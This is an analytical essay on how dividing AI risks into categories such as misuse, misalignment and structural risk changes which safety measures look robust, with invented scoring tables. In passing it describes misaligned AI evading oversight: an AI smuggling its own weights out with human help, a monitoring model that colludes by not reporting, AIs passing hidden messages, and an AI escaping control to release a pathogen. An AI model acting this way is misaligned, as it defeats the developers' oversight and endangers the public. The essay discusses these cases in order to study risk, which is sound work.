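# How the division of AI risks into categories makes safety measures look robust or narrow

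## Threat models, risk categories and what "robust" can mean

AI safety is the effort to prevent or limit serious harm from artificial intelligence. People may use AI deliberately to hurt others (misuse), an AI system may pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend (misalignment), or competition and weak institutions may lead to a bad outcome with no single culprit (structural risk). Nobody knows which of these will matter most, so funders, governments and researchers often look for measures that help against several of them, which they call robust. Whether a measure counts as robust depends partly on what it does and partly on how the person judging it has categorized the risks. A broad measure can look narrow under a different set of categories, even though its effects are the same.

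Masks and cleaner indoor air show how this happens. A reusable rubber respirator filters out about 99% of the particles its wearer would otherwise inhale, while air filters, ultraviolet light and disinfecting vapours remove or kill germs already in a room. *The four pillars*, a proposal for defence against biological catastrophe, recommends both and calls them robustly "future-proof" because any pathogen must enter a human body before it can do harm. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, head of biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out the same plan in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. When Wiblin called the plan robust, the dangers under discussion were a state bioweapons programme gone wrong, terrorists or a rogue AI releasing an engineered pathogen, and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

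The same equipment has a much smaller place on other lists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, groups severe harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It places measures to harden society's defences under misuse, and its example is rapidly patching critical infrastructure. If masks and air filters belong anywhere on that list, they also belong under misuse, only one of the four areas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise codes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional and caused by humans. Anyone who started from that coding would have little reason to think of a mask as protection against a misaligned AI.

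In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses a fictional forecast in which a misaligned AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in 2030. He argues that technologies including air filtering, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would make such a clean victory much less realistic. The same equipment therefore counts as a defence against human criminals in one document and against AI takeover in another.

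### "Robustly good" work in alignment research

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, used the word in a similar way some years before the biodefence plan. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) sorts the field into five approaches. One starts from a specific account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and looks for work that would block it. Another, "robustly good approaches", starts from uncertainty about what will go wrong and favours work that seems useful in many scenarios. Nanda's leading example is interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Nanda also lists forecasting and robustness in the separate, technical sense used in machine learning, where it means that a system keeps working on unfamiliar data.

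Nanda called interpretability robust only in the sense that many rough arguments favoured it, and he allowed that the downsides might still outweigh the benefits. He also doubted that any categorisation of the field would fit it cleanly. The accounts of catastrophe he considered most prominent were an AI that deceives its makers until it can seize power, AI systems that optimise measurable stand-ins for what people value, and failures of coordination in a world with many powerful AIs. Interpretability plausibly helps with each. But these accounts do not include deliberate misuse, and interpretability may help much less against a terrorist whose AI system does exactly what its user wants. The case for calling interpretability robust is good for the scenarios Nanda had in mind, but someone who also worries about terrorism could reasonably hesitate to accept it.

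### Threat models, origins and means

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means, with what abilities and to what end. The threat's origin is a person, an AI system, an accident or nature. The means is how it causes harm, for instance through a pathogen, a cyberattack or persuasion.

Ability needs its own category, because attackers with the same origin can differ enormously in what they can do. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie puts the chemical and biological weapons budget of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo at something like $3 million a year. He reports that some scientists estimate making mirror bacteria would cost around $500 million. Such a cult would have about two orders of magnitude too little money, and too few of the necessary scientists, while a government programme might have enough of both. A defence that works against the cult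 could therefore fail against the government, even though both attackers are human and both use biological means.

Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none. "Scenario" is a wider term for any possible course of events that ends in harm. A division of risks sorts scenarios into categories, and a taxonomy is a published division.

Chin surveys earlier work that divides catastrophic or existential AI risk into two, three, four or six types, so a measure that helps in two categories can cover all of them or only a third. Many published taxonomies also mix the origins of harm with the means. By Chin's account, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control concerns an AI system as the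 origin of harm, while the other entries concern means, so a misaligned AI that spreads a pathogen would belong under two headings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar mixture in its examples of how society can become more resilient. It pairs the screening of DNA orders with AI-enabled biological risks and incident response with AI-assisted cyberattacks, but pairs human checks on AI decisions with problems of reliability and control.

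Overlap of this kind affects any count of categories, because a single scenario can count twice in a measure's favor. Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. Counting is simplest when every scenario sits in exactly one category, but even then the choice of categories matters a good deal.

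### Three senses of robustness

Suppose each scenario *s* has a weight *w*(*s*), equal to its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. A measure removes a share *r*(*s*) of that expected loss. If the measure halves the expected loss from a scenario, *r*(*s*) is 50%. If it makes the scenario worse, *r*(*s*) is negative. A category's score is the weighted average of *r* over the scenarios in it:

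score of category *C* = Σ *w*(*s*)*r*(*s*) ÷ Σ *w*(*s*), with both sums over the scenarios in *C*

People who call a measure robust usually have in mind something like a category count: the number of categories in which the measure lowers risk by at least some chosen amount. They tend to report it against the number of categories on the list, as in "this helps with two of the three big risks". A more cautious person, who worries about being caught out by whichever threat turns up, might look at the worst-category score, which is the score in the category where the measure does least. Someone who simply wants the largest reduction in expected harm would look at the total effect:

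total effect = Σ *w*(*s*)*r*(*s*), summed over all scenarios

The last formula doesn't use categories, but its inputs must account for harm that moves from one scenario to another. If masks block a biological attack, for example, the attacker may turn to a cyberattack instead. An accurate value of *r* for the cyberattack scenario would then be negative, to include the harm that has moved there.

### A worked example

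The weights below are invented and add up to 100 for convenience. "Biodefence" means masks, clean air and similar protections, and "alignment work" means research that makes AI systems less likely to pursue unintended aims. The numbers in brackets are the points of expected loss removed, calculated by multiplying the weight by the share.

| Scenario | Weight | Biodefence removes | Alignment work removes |
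|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human attacker with a pathogen | 30 | 50% (15) | 0% (0) |
| Human attacker with a cyberattack | 20 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Misaligned AI with a pathogen | 10 | 30% (3) | 50% (5) |
| Misaligned AI with a cyberattack | 10 | 0% (0) | 50% (5) |
| Structural harm | 30 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| **Total effect** | **100** | **18** | **10** |

Biodefence removes 18 points and alignment work removes 10. We can say that a measure "helps" in a category if it scores at least 10% there, and then sort the same five scenarios into categories in different ways.

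| Division | Category and weight | Biodefence score | Alignment score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| By origin | Human attackers, 50 | 30% | 0% |
| | Misaligned AI, 20 | 15% | 50% |
| | Structural, 30 | 0% | 0% |
| | *Categories helped* | *2 of 3* | *1 of 3* |
| By means | Pathogens, 40 | 45% | 12.5% |
| | Cyberattacks, 30 | 0% | 16.7% |
| | Structural, 30 | 0% | 0% |
| | *Categories helped* | *1 of 3* | *2 of 3* |
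| Attackers merged | All attackers, 70 | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| | Structural, 30 | 0% | 0% |
| | *Categories helped* | *1 of 2* | *1 of 2* |

When threats are sorted by origin, biodefence is the robust option and alignment work the specialised one. Sorting them by means reverses this, and putting all attackers in one category makes the two equally robust. The total effects remain 18 and 10 in every case, because the measures and threats are the same.

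The reversal occurs because biodefence targets one means of harm, the pathogen, while alignment work targets one origin, the misaligned AI. Pathogens can come from either origin, so biodefence can count in two categories when risks are listed by origin. A misaligned AI can use either means, so alignment work can count in two categories when risks are listed by means.

A division of risks can mislead even when it was made in good faith. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because they think dealing with bad human actors takes very different steps from dealing with bad AI actors. That is a sensible way for a developer to organise its engineering. It becomes misleading only when somebody uses the categories to rank measures by breadth, which is not what the developer chose them for.

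The results also depend on the threshold. If it rises from 10% to 20%, biodefence counts as helping in only one of the three categories by origin, because its 15% reduction in risk from misaligned AI no longer qualifies. Alignment work drops from two categories by means to none. Claims that a measure "helps with" a risk usually come without a threshold, so readers cannot tell a 12.5% reduction from a 50% one.

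The worst-category score is zero for both measures under all three divisions, because neither does anything about structural harm. Without structural risk, which Shah and colleagues also set aside in their paper, biodefence's worst score is 15% and alignment work's is 0% when risks are divided by origin. When risks are divided by means, biodefence's is 0% and alignment work's is 12.5%. So the choice of categories affects a cautious planner, who goes by the worst score, no less than somebody who counts categories.

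### Splitting and merging categories

The scores in the tables change because a category's score is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, so it lies between them (or equals both, if they are the same). For example, biodefence scores 25.7% for "all attackers". Splitting that category by origin gives scores of 30% and 15%, while splitting it by means gives 45% and 0%.

Splitting a category can never raise the worst-category score, because at least one part must score as low as the whole did, or lower, and the other categories keep their scores. Biodefence's worst score, with structural harm left out, falls from 25.7% to 15% or 0%, depending on the split. Alignment work's falls from 14.3% to 0% or 12.5%. Merging categories can only raise the worst score or leave it unchanged.

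If risks are divided finely enough, almost any safety measure will score zero in at least one category. For example, "human attacker with a pathogen" could be split into airborne and waterborne attacks, and a mask does nothing for people who drink contaminated water. The split would reveal a real gap in the defence that already existed.

The count is less predictable. Splitting the single category of all attackers by origin takes biodefence from helping in 1 of 2 categories to 2 of 3, and alignment work from 1 of 2 to 1 of 3. Splitting it by means swaps these results. The proportion of categories helped can therefore rise or fall. The number of categories helped cannot fall through splitting alone, because at least one part always scores as high as the whole. It can fall when somebody regroups the scenarios, merging some and splitting others, which is how biodefence drops from two categories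 to one between the list of origins and the list of means.

An advocate can make use of this, knowingly or not, by dividing risks finely where a favoured measure works and coarsely everywhere else. The research organisation RAND, for example, matches physical defences to three kinds of airborne pathogen: one that passes quickly from person to person, one that spreads widely before symptoms appear, and one that persists in the environment. Its defences against the first and third include respirators or other protective equipment, and its defences against the second include early detection. This division is useful for planning a stockpile, and it doesn't depend on who released the pathogen. But if those three entries replace the single heading "pathogens" in the list of means, protective equipment goes from helping in 1 category of 3 to helping in at least 2 of 5, even though the equipment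 hasn't improved.

Measures look most robust when all the categories are merged into one. With a single category called "AI risk", each measure's score is its total effect divided by the total weight, which is 18% for biodefence and 10% for alignment work. Both reach the threshold, so both count as helping in every category, because there is only one. The worst-category score is now the overall average, which is above zero for any measure that does more good than harm. A measure that is useless against four scenarios out of five can therefore look robust if it does enough against the fifth. Broad categories such as "catastrophic risk" or "attacks by capable adversaries" have a weaker form of the same effect.

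### What the total effect still depends on

The total effect of a safety measure doesn't depend on how risks are grouped, but it reflects size rather than robustness. A measure could have a large total effect because of one heavily weighted scenario and do nothing in any other, and most people would hesitate to call that robust.

It also depends on which scenarios are on the list. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. To limit what a rogue AI could do, Gruetzemacher suggests, among other measures, regulating technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses, including the equipment for engineering pathogens. He says such rules would also make catastrophes caused by terrorists less likely. He presents this as an additional benefit because attacks by people fall outside the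 scenarios he set out to manage, but it would be the main benefit for somebody who began with terrorism. In the invented example, restricting the list to misaligned AI would cut biodefence's total from 18 to 3 and leave alignment work's at 10, so alignment work would rank above biodefence.

The weights can change the result just as the categories can. If all five scenarios are kept but the weight on human attackers with pathogens drops from 30 to 14, the two measures tie at 10 points each. Below 14, alignment work scores higher. People disagree about the relative danger of terrorists and misaligned AI by far more than a factor of two, and rearranging the categories won't settle that disagreement. Changing the categories also tends to change the weights, even though they could in principle stay fixed, because people's probability estimates tend to shift with the categories they are shown,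 an effect known as partition dependence.

### Changing the origin and nothing else

One way to test a measure's breadth is to compare two threat models with the same means and ability, one with a human origin and one with an AI origin. If the measure removes the same share of the expected loss from each, it is origin-neutral. In symbols, *r*(human, means, ability) = *r*(AI, means, ability). Because the test compares only two scenarios, the result doesn't depend on how risks are divided into categories.

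Alignment work fails this test because it is designed to change the AI's aims. In the example, it halves the risk from a misaligned AI with a pathogen but does not reduce the risk from a human with one.

Biodefence is harder to interpret. It removes 50% of the risk from a human attacker with a pathogen but only 30% when the attacker is a misaligned AI. This gap does not by itself show that biodefence fails to be origin-neutral, because the table fixes the attacker's means but not its ability. Perhaps the lower figure reflects an assumption that an AI would design a better pathogen, such as the quietly spreading kind in the scenario Buterin discusses, since people do not put on masks against an outbreak they have not noticed. But a government laboratory could in principle build such a pathogen too, and *The four pillars* includes early detection for this reason, without supposing that an AI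 is responsible. If masks work equally badly against a silent pathogen whoever releases it, they are origin-neutral, and the gap in the table comes from ability.

The gap might also remain when the human and AI attackers are equally skilled. An AI that did not need a living human society might keep attacking survivors after an equally skilled human group would stop, and masks would then prevent less of the loss. In that case, whether the attacker was human or AI would itself matter, and a claim that biodefence protects equally well against both would be wrong by some definite amount.

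The test separates two explanations for why a measure covers many of the origins on a list. The measure may work on a means that different attackers share, or it may have several distinct effects that happen to fall under different headings. In the second case, evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. A measure that passes the test is not necessarily good, or broad in every respect. Masks, for example, are no use against a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI launches it. The test also can't be applied to structural harm, which has no attacker whose origin could be switched.

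The hard part of comparing human and AI attackers is matching them for ability. Past human attackers, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet bioweapons programme, varied widely in budget and skill, whereas the AI attacker in these comparisons is mostly hypothetical. Anyone who reports that a measure works less well against AI should therefore state how capable the AI is, and whether the measure would work any better against equally capable people.

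## Dividing AI risk into misuse, misalignment and structural risk

For some years, writers on AI policy mostly divided risks into misuse and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. Structural harm, which has no attacker, did not fit this division. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the division draws attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, although the chain of causes is often much longer.

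Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the First World War. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

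Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discussed an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations found that it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

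The structural view differs from the other two on how much one person could have done to prevent a harm. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents assume that a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely. On the structural view, this would often have changed very little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

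Zwetsloot and Dafoe devoted much of their conclusion to who should work on the problem. People worried about misuse were consulting experts in fields such as biotechnology, and people worried about accidents were consulting machine-learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join these experts. They also wanted more effort on international norms, since no company or country can remove competitive pressure on its own.

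### From a research agenda to a standard list

The category of accidents also began as a way to define an area of research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to highlight problems that were ready for experiments. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and gave the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. Near the end, the paper lists deliberate misuse, which it calls "abuse", among related topics such as privacy and fairness. They expected their kind of work to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks". Since they had set misuse aside, they presumably meant mostly a variety of accidents.

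*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) dealt with misuse. Its 26 authors included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, who was first author on the 2016 paper on accidents, so at least some of the people involved saw no need to choose between the two concerns. By 2022 the three categories were routine. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on European Union law, refers to "accident, misuse, and structural risks", with footnotes to Brundage and colleagues and to Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

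Zwetsloot and Dafoe, however, had written of a structural "perspective", and they applied it to the Uber crash, which most people would call an accident. Some researchers who later tried to clarify the idea concluded that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, because any risk can be looked at that way. A perspective has no scenarios of its own, so someone judging how robust a safety measure is cannot give it a weight or score the measure on it.

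People can also subdivide structural risk. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) distinguishes structural causes, causes that begin with AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. If these three replaced the single structural category, a measure that helped only with accidents and misuse would address two categories out of five instead of two out of three.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

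In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects that people still treat accidents and misuse as if they covered everything. He argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation prevents it, as he would with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. He thinks "accident" sounds too innocent for this, since the developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, so he finds "misuse" too villainous a word for people who are mostly just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

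Several readers defended the distinction in the discussion under Krueger's post. Steven Byrnes wanted separate terms for an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He reported that newcomers tend to assume he means the deliberate case, even after he has corrected them many times. Rob Bensinger agreed that it is natural to ask whether the developers intended the outcome, even if the terminology is poor. He would count a would-be dictator who loses control of his own AI as an accident, because the dictator's plans no longer affect the result.

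This defends the distinction well as an account of where a threat comes from, but the word "intended" is ambiguous. Krueger asked whether it means that people sought an outcome or merely that they could predict it. Lawyers distinguish between intent, knowledge of a side effect, recklessness about a known danger and negligence about a danger that someone should have known about. Krueger's reckless developers fall somewhere in the middle of this scale, but the two-way division counts all the harm they cause as accidental. Byrnes himself gave a case that fits neither label, in which two countries use AI to fight a war and the crossfire kills everyone. He eventually agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy, but he still thought the question about designers' intentions had a fairly solid answer in the cases that worried him most.

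Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, disagreed that the word "accident" excuses people. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Byrnes added the example of Three Mile Island, where the official commission had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses both disasters, along with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, as examples of organisations drifting towards failure, and argues that AI developers face the same pressures. Shah therefore treats the 737 MAX crashes as typical accidents and the paper treats them as structural failures, though they don't obviously disagree about what happened.

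Krueger conceded that Shah had a point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. If Krueger is right about the size of structural risk, measures that dealt with accidents and misuse would look complete if those were the only two categories, but would leave most of the danger in place.

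One of the researchers who had tried to clarify structural risk later doubted that the categories were worth the trouble. When something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or bad incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each disaster by the cause that contributed most, but it is unclear how to measure that. The Uber crash involved both poor judgement and bad incentives, so a measure that would have prevented it could count as addressing one category or two, depending on how one classifies mixed causes.

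### Google DeepMind's four areas

The 2025 plan by Shah, Dafoe and colleagues has no accidents category and divides most of what used to go there by what the AI system knew. If the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, that is misalignment. If it did not know that its outputs would lead to harm, that is a mistake, as when an AI agent burns out a power line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. "Knowing" is used very broadly here and can cover biases that the system could not put into words.

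Shah and colleagues chose their risk areas to group pathways to harm that similar measures could address. They therefore sorted the pathways by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject areas such as cyberattacks. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. Whether a risk has an adversary therefore largely determines whether the plan covers it.

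The measures overlap more than this division might suggest. Monitoring, access controls, rapid software patching and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, all appear under both misuse and misalignment. Techniques for suppressing what a model has learned also appear under both. They are meant to prevent misuse by removing dangerous abilities, and misalignment by stopping a model from absorbing the idea, common in online writing, that powerful AI systems turn against people. Shah and colleagues also expect alignment research to help somewhat with structural risks, because regulators could then require models to follow a chosen specification.

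Some safety measures that appear under both misuse and misalignment overlap mainly in name. A monitor for misuse may examine a user's prompts, past conversations and background, and it may end the chat or switch the user to a weaker model. A monitor for misalignment examines what the AI system is doing, and it may replace a suspicious action or send it for an audit. Its designers must also allow for a monitoring model that is itself misaligned and deliberately fails to report what it sees. Evidence that a misuse monitor works is therefore only weak evidence that a misalignment monitor will. Patching more plausibly covers both risks, since fixing a software vulnerability blocks a human attacker and an equally capable AI in the same way.

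Early detection of pandemics has the opposite problem: it looks narrow in Shah and colleagues' plan. They list it only under misuse, because that is the chapter where they discuss society's defences. One of their examples is sequencing genetic material in wastewater to find fragments that are spreading nearly exponentially. A pathogen released by a misaligned AI would leave the same traces.

### Misuse by people in charge

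Misuse may also be worth splitting into two categories. The word covers weak actors, such as terrorists, who gain destructive abilities they used to lack. It also covers people who are already powerful, such as the head of an AI company or a government, who could use AI to gain far more power over everyone else. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, might stop a terrorist. Restrictions on users do little against a company's own leaders, who may be able to lift them, or against a government that seizes the system. Protection against theft doesn't help when the person giving the orders has the authority to give them, and an AI that reliably obeys its owners could increase the risk from powerful people.

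Measures against this second threat are different. They include openness about what AI companies are doing, so that a small group cannot gather power in secret, and controls on what insiders can do. A company that works only on stopping terrorists but calls this work on "misuse" may give the impression that it is also addressing its own potential for abuse.

The separation is less clear than this suggests. A chief executive planning a takeover might find that the company's model refuses to help, and would then need a version that doesn't refuse. The company could restrict access to that version, but the restrictions would be much less useful if anyone could easily trick the ordinary model. So refusal training can help somewhat, at least where a company has good internal controls. It would do very little against a government that uses AI for more routine repression, such as watching dissidents.

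A developer that draws up risk categories can easily miss harm that its own leaders intend. Shah and colleagues define misuse, misalignment and mistakes in terms of harm the developer did not intend, so none of the three definitions fits this case. Structural risk doesn't fit well either, because changing one person's behaviour might have been enough to prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues do mention, under misuse, that AI may concentrate power among those who control it, and they don't claim their list is exhaustive. But a planner who worked strictly from the four definitions could leave this threat out.

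Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, instead sort risks into six types by asking about the AI's creators. They ask whether one identifiable group is accountable for the AI, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected substantial risk, whether they intended harm and whether they were acting for a state. A company head who builds an AI to seize power would come under "criminal weaponization". Krueger's reckless developers fall under a separate type, "willful indifference", which covers creators who knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something like profit or influence.

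### When remedies define the categories

The argument for splitting misuse relies on the principle that threats with different solutions belong in different categories, and Shah and colleagues rely on something similar. This is a sensible way to plan, but it tends to make each remedy look narrow, because the planner has drawn the category around the threats that the remedy can handle. When misuse is a single category, refusal training nominally helps with all of it. After the split, refusal training helps mainly with one of two kinds. There is also no obvious place to stop splitting, since two threats rarely call for exactly the same response.

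How narrow a measure looks still depends on how people count scenarios. Suppose somebody assigns each of the five invented scenarios from the earlier worked example to the measure that reduces it most. The scenario with human attackers using pathogens goes to biodefence. Both misaligned-AI scenarios go to alignment work, which removes 50% of the risk from an AI with a pathogen, compared with 30% for biodefence. The other two scenarios, which neither measure reduces, form a third category.

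| Category | Weight | Biodefence score | Alignment score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best reduced by biodefence | 30 | 50% | 0% |
| Best reduced by alignment work | 20 | 15% | 50% |
| Reduced by neither | 50 | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 10%, biodefence still counts as helping in two of the three categories, because its secondary effect on misaligned AI is large enough. At 20%, it counts as helping in only one. Alignment work helps in one category at either threshold. Categories drawn around remedies can therefore still show a measure's breadth, if someone scores every measure in every category. Readers miss that breadth when they assume the heading above a measure covers everything it does, as they might with wastewater sequencing in Google DeepMind's plan.

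Sorting by origin has the opposite bias, since a defence that acts on the pathogen counts as effective against every origin on the list. Sorting by fault can have a similar effect. In Critch and Russell's scheme, an AI that escapes its makers' control would be "worse than expected" if they had thought it safe, and a case of "willful indifference" if they had known the danger and released it anyway. If the AI then spread a pathogen, masks would work equally well in both cases. An alignment technique would also work equally well in both, provided that the indifferent makers used it.

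### Blame, work and the choice of measures

Critch and Russell write that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. They point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but be useless. But people also divide risks to assign blame or work, and a division that suits one of these purposes may suit the others badly.

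In the Uber case, an inquiry into blame would examine the engineers who switched off the brake and the managers who pressured them, and it would have to establish the engineers' state of mind. Somebody assigning research might have sent the problem to computer vision specialists, who would have been the wrong people. Somebody choosing a safety measure would not need to know the engineers' state of mind, because a rule that the emergency brake must stay on could have helped whether they were careless, ambitious or malicious.

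In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, to find where to intervene. They hold people responsible for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and no single actor for systemic risks. This works well when the responsible party is also the easiest one to influence. But whoever is responsible for an engineered pathogen may be out of reach, and cleaning the air that potential victims breathe may be more practical.

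The table applies the definitions in four of these divisions to three invented cases.

| Division | A terrorist gets a company's AI to help make a pathogen | A company ignores known dangers, and its AI escapes and releases a pathogen | A company's head builds an AI to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Misuse | Accident | Misuse |
| Six types, by accountability | Depends on what the company expected | Willful indifference | Criminal weaponization |
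| Four areas, by adversary | Misuse | Misalignment | None fits well |
| Three causes, by responsibility | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse |

Masks would help in both pathogen cases. They would therefore help in both categories of the oldest division, two of the four in Google DeepMind's and two of the three in the textbook's. They might help in only one of the six types, if the company that supplied the terrorist had also known the danger and gone ahead.

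Measures against recklessness vary even more in how robust they look. Grey and Segerie treat corporate indifference as a "risk amplifier", along with competitive races, accidents and failures of coordination, and say that amplifiers make every category of risk worse. A law that made companies pay for the harm they knowingly allow could therefore count in all three of their categories, whereas it addresses one of Critch and Russell's six types. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which it defines as conditions that contribute to several risks, so anything that reduces such a factor looks robust almost by definition.

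*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) contains separate lists for AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics list has a heading for malicious use, and the safety list has one that covers systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. But the safety list also includes AI-assisted coups and the design of biochemical weapons, as examples of risks in particular domains. If work is assigned by heading, a measure against malicious use could seem central to AI ethics and marginal to AI safety, even though both fields have reason to care about it.

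No single division seems likely to serve all three purposes well. A more flexible approach is to record several facts about each risk and group the risks later. *The AI risk repository* (2024) comes close to this, with one set of codes for the subject of a risk and another for its causes, including whether a human or an AI system is responsible and whether the harm is intentional. Of its entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 75% describe intentional acts by humans, so "misuse" is a fair summary of how the literature presents them. No combination of responsible party and intent accounts for more than 32% of the entries on risks from several interacting AI systems, so any single label would misdescribe most of them. These percentages count descriptions in published sources and don't measure how likely or severe each risk is.

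## Treating every attacker as one capable adversary

If the distinction between misuse and misalignment causes so much trouble, people who plan safety measures could drop it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested this in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), which drew on research he had done at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He noticed that the other speakers at the event disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but all included misuse and misalignment. He called his alternative a provocation.

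### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

Ngo begins with the shift from AI tools to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A person can misuse an agent by giving it a harmful task and leaving it to work. A misaligned agent might do the same things without being told to. The two cases differ mainly in how they start, and Ngo doubts that this is the right way to sort threats.

He then argues that technical work against one threat largely addresses the other too. Developers need to monitor both what users ask for and what AI systems do, and they can use much of the same apparatus for each. They also need to detect AI systems that behave well until they switch to a different plan. This resembles the search for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model, because in both cases a rare input radically changes what the system does. AI systems might also pass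 each other hidden messages that lead the recipient to do something bad. Ngo compares this to jailbreaking, in which a person writes a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

The comparison with backdoors is probably the best of these. A detector that looks for sudden changes in behaviour can be used whether a person planted the trigger or the model learned it in training. But researchers usually test such detectors on backdoors they planted themselves, and success in those tests might not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. The case for shared monitoring is weaker because the two kinds of monitor in Google DeepMind's plan work so differently.

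Ngo's second step concerns governance. He points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and that governments will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it openly. Yet people often treat biological weapons as a problem of terrorists misusing openly released AI. Somebody who worries mainly about governments might want more open release, because it helps defenders. Misaligned AIs also pose very different threats depending on whether they run on a single server in the Bahamas, in a product that a company has deployed to a million people, or throughout a major military.

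This second step is a good objection to "misuse" and "misalignment" as categories, but it doesn't favour having fewer categories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that small groups and governments each account for 30 points of expected loss, and that releasing a model openly raises the risk from small groups by 20% and lowers the risk from governments by 20%. The release adds 6 points of expected loss from small groups and removes 6 from governments. In a single category for all capable adversaries, these changes would cancel out, and a planner might conclude that the release hardly matters.

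Ngo's replacement keeps the difference in scale. He defines a misaligned coalition as a group of humans and AIs, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, that is trying to grab power illegitimately. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which, and Ngo thinks this doesn't matter for most technical and governance work. He has no settled classification of coalitions but places them on a range from small to large. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI becoming too decentralised, and people who fear large ones worry about it becoming too centralised. He would like a frame that deals with both, partly because he fears that AI safety will otherwise split along party lines.

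So he divides threats by size instead of origin, and this changes which measures look robust. Masks that work against both a terrorist's pathogen and a government's would help at both ends of his range, while controls on who may use a model would help mainly at the small end. His division also leaves out threats from actors who aren't trying to grab power, such as a company that causes a disaster through carelessness or a cult that only wants to kill people.

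### Nadella's insider risks

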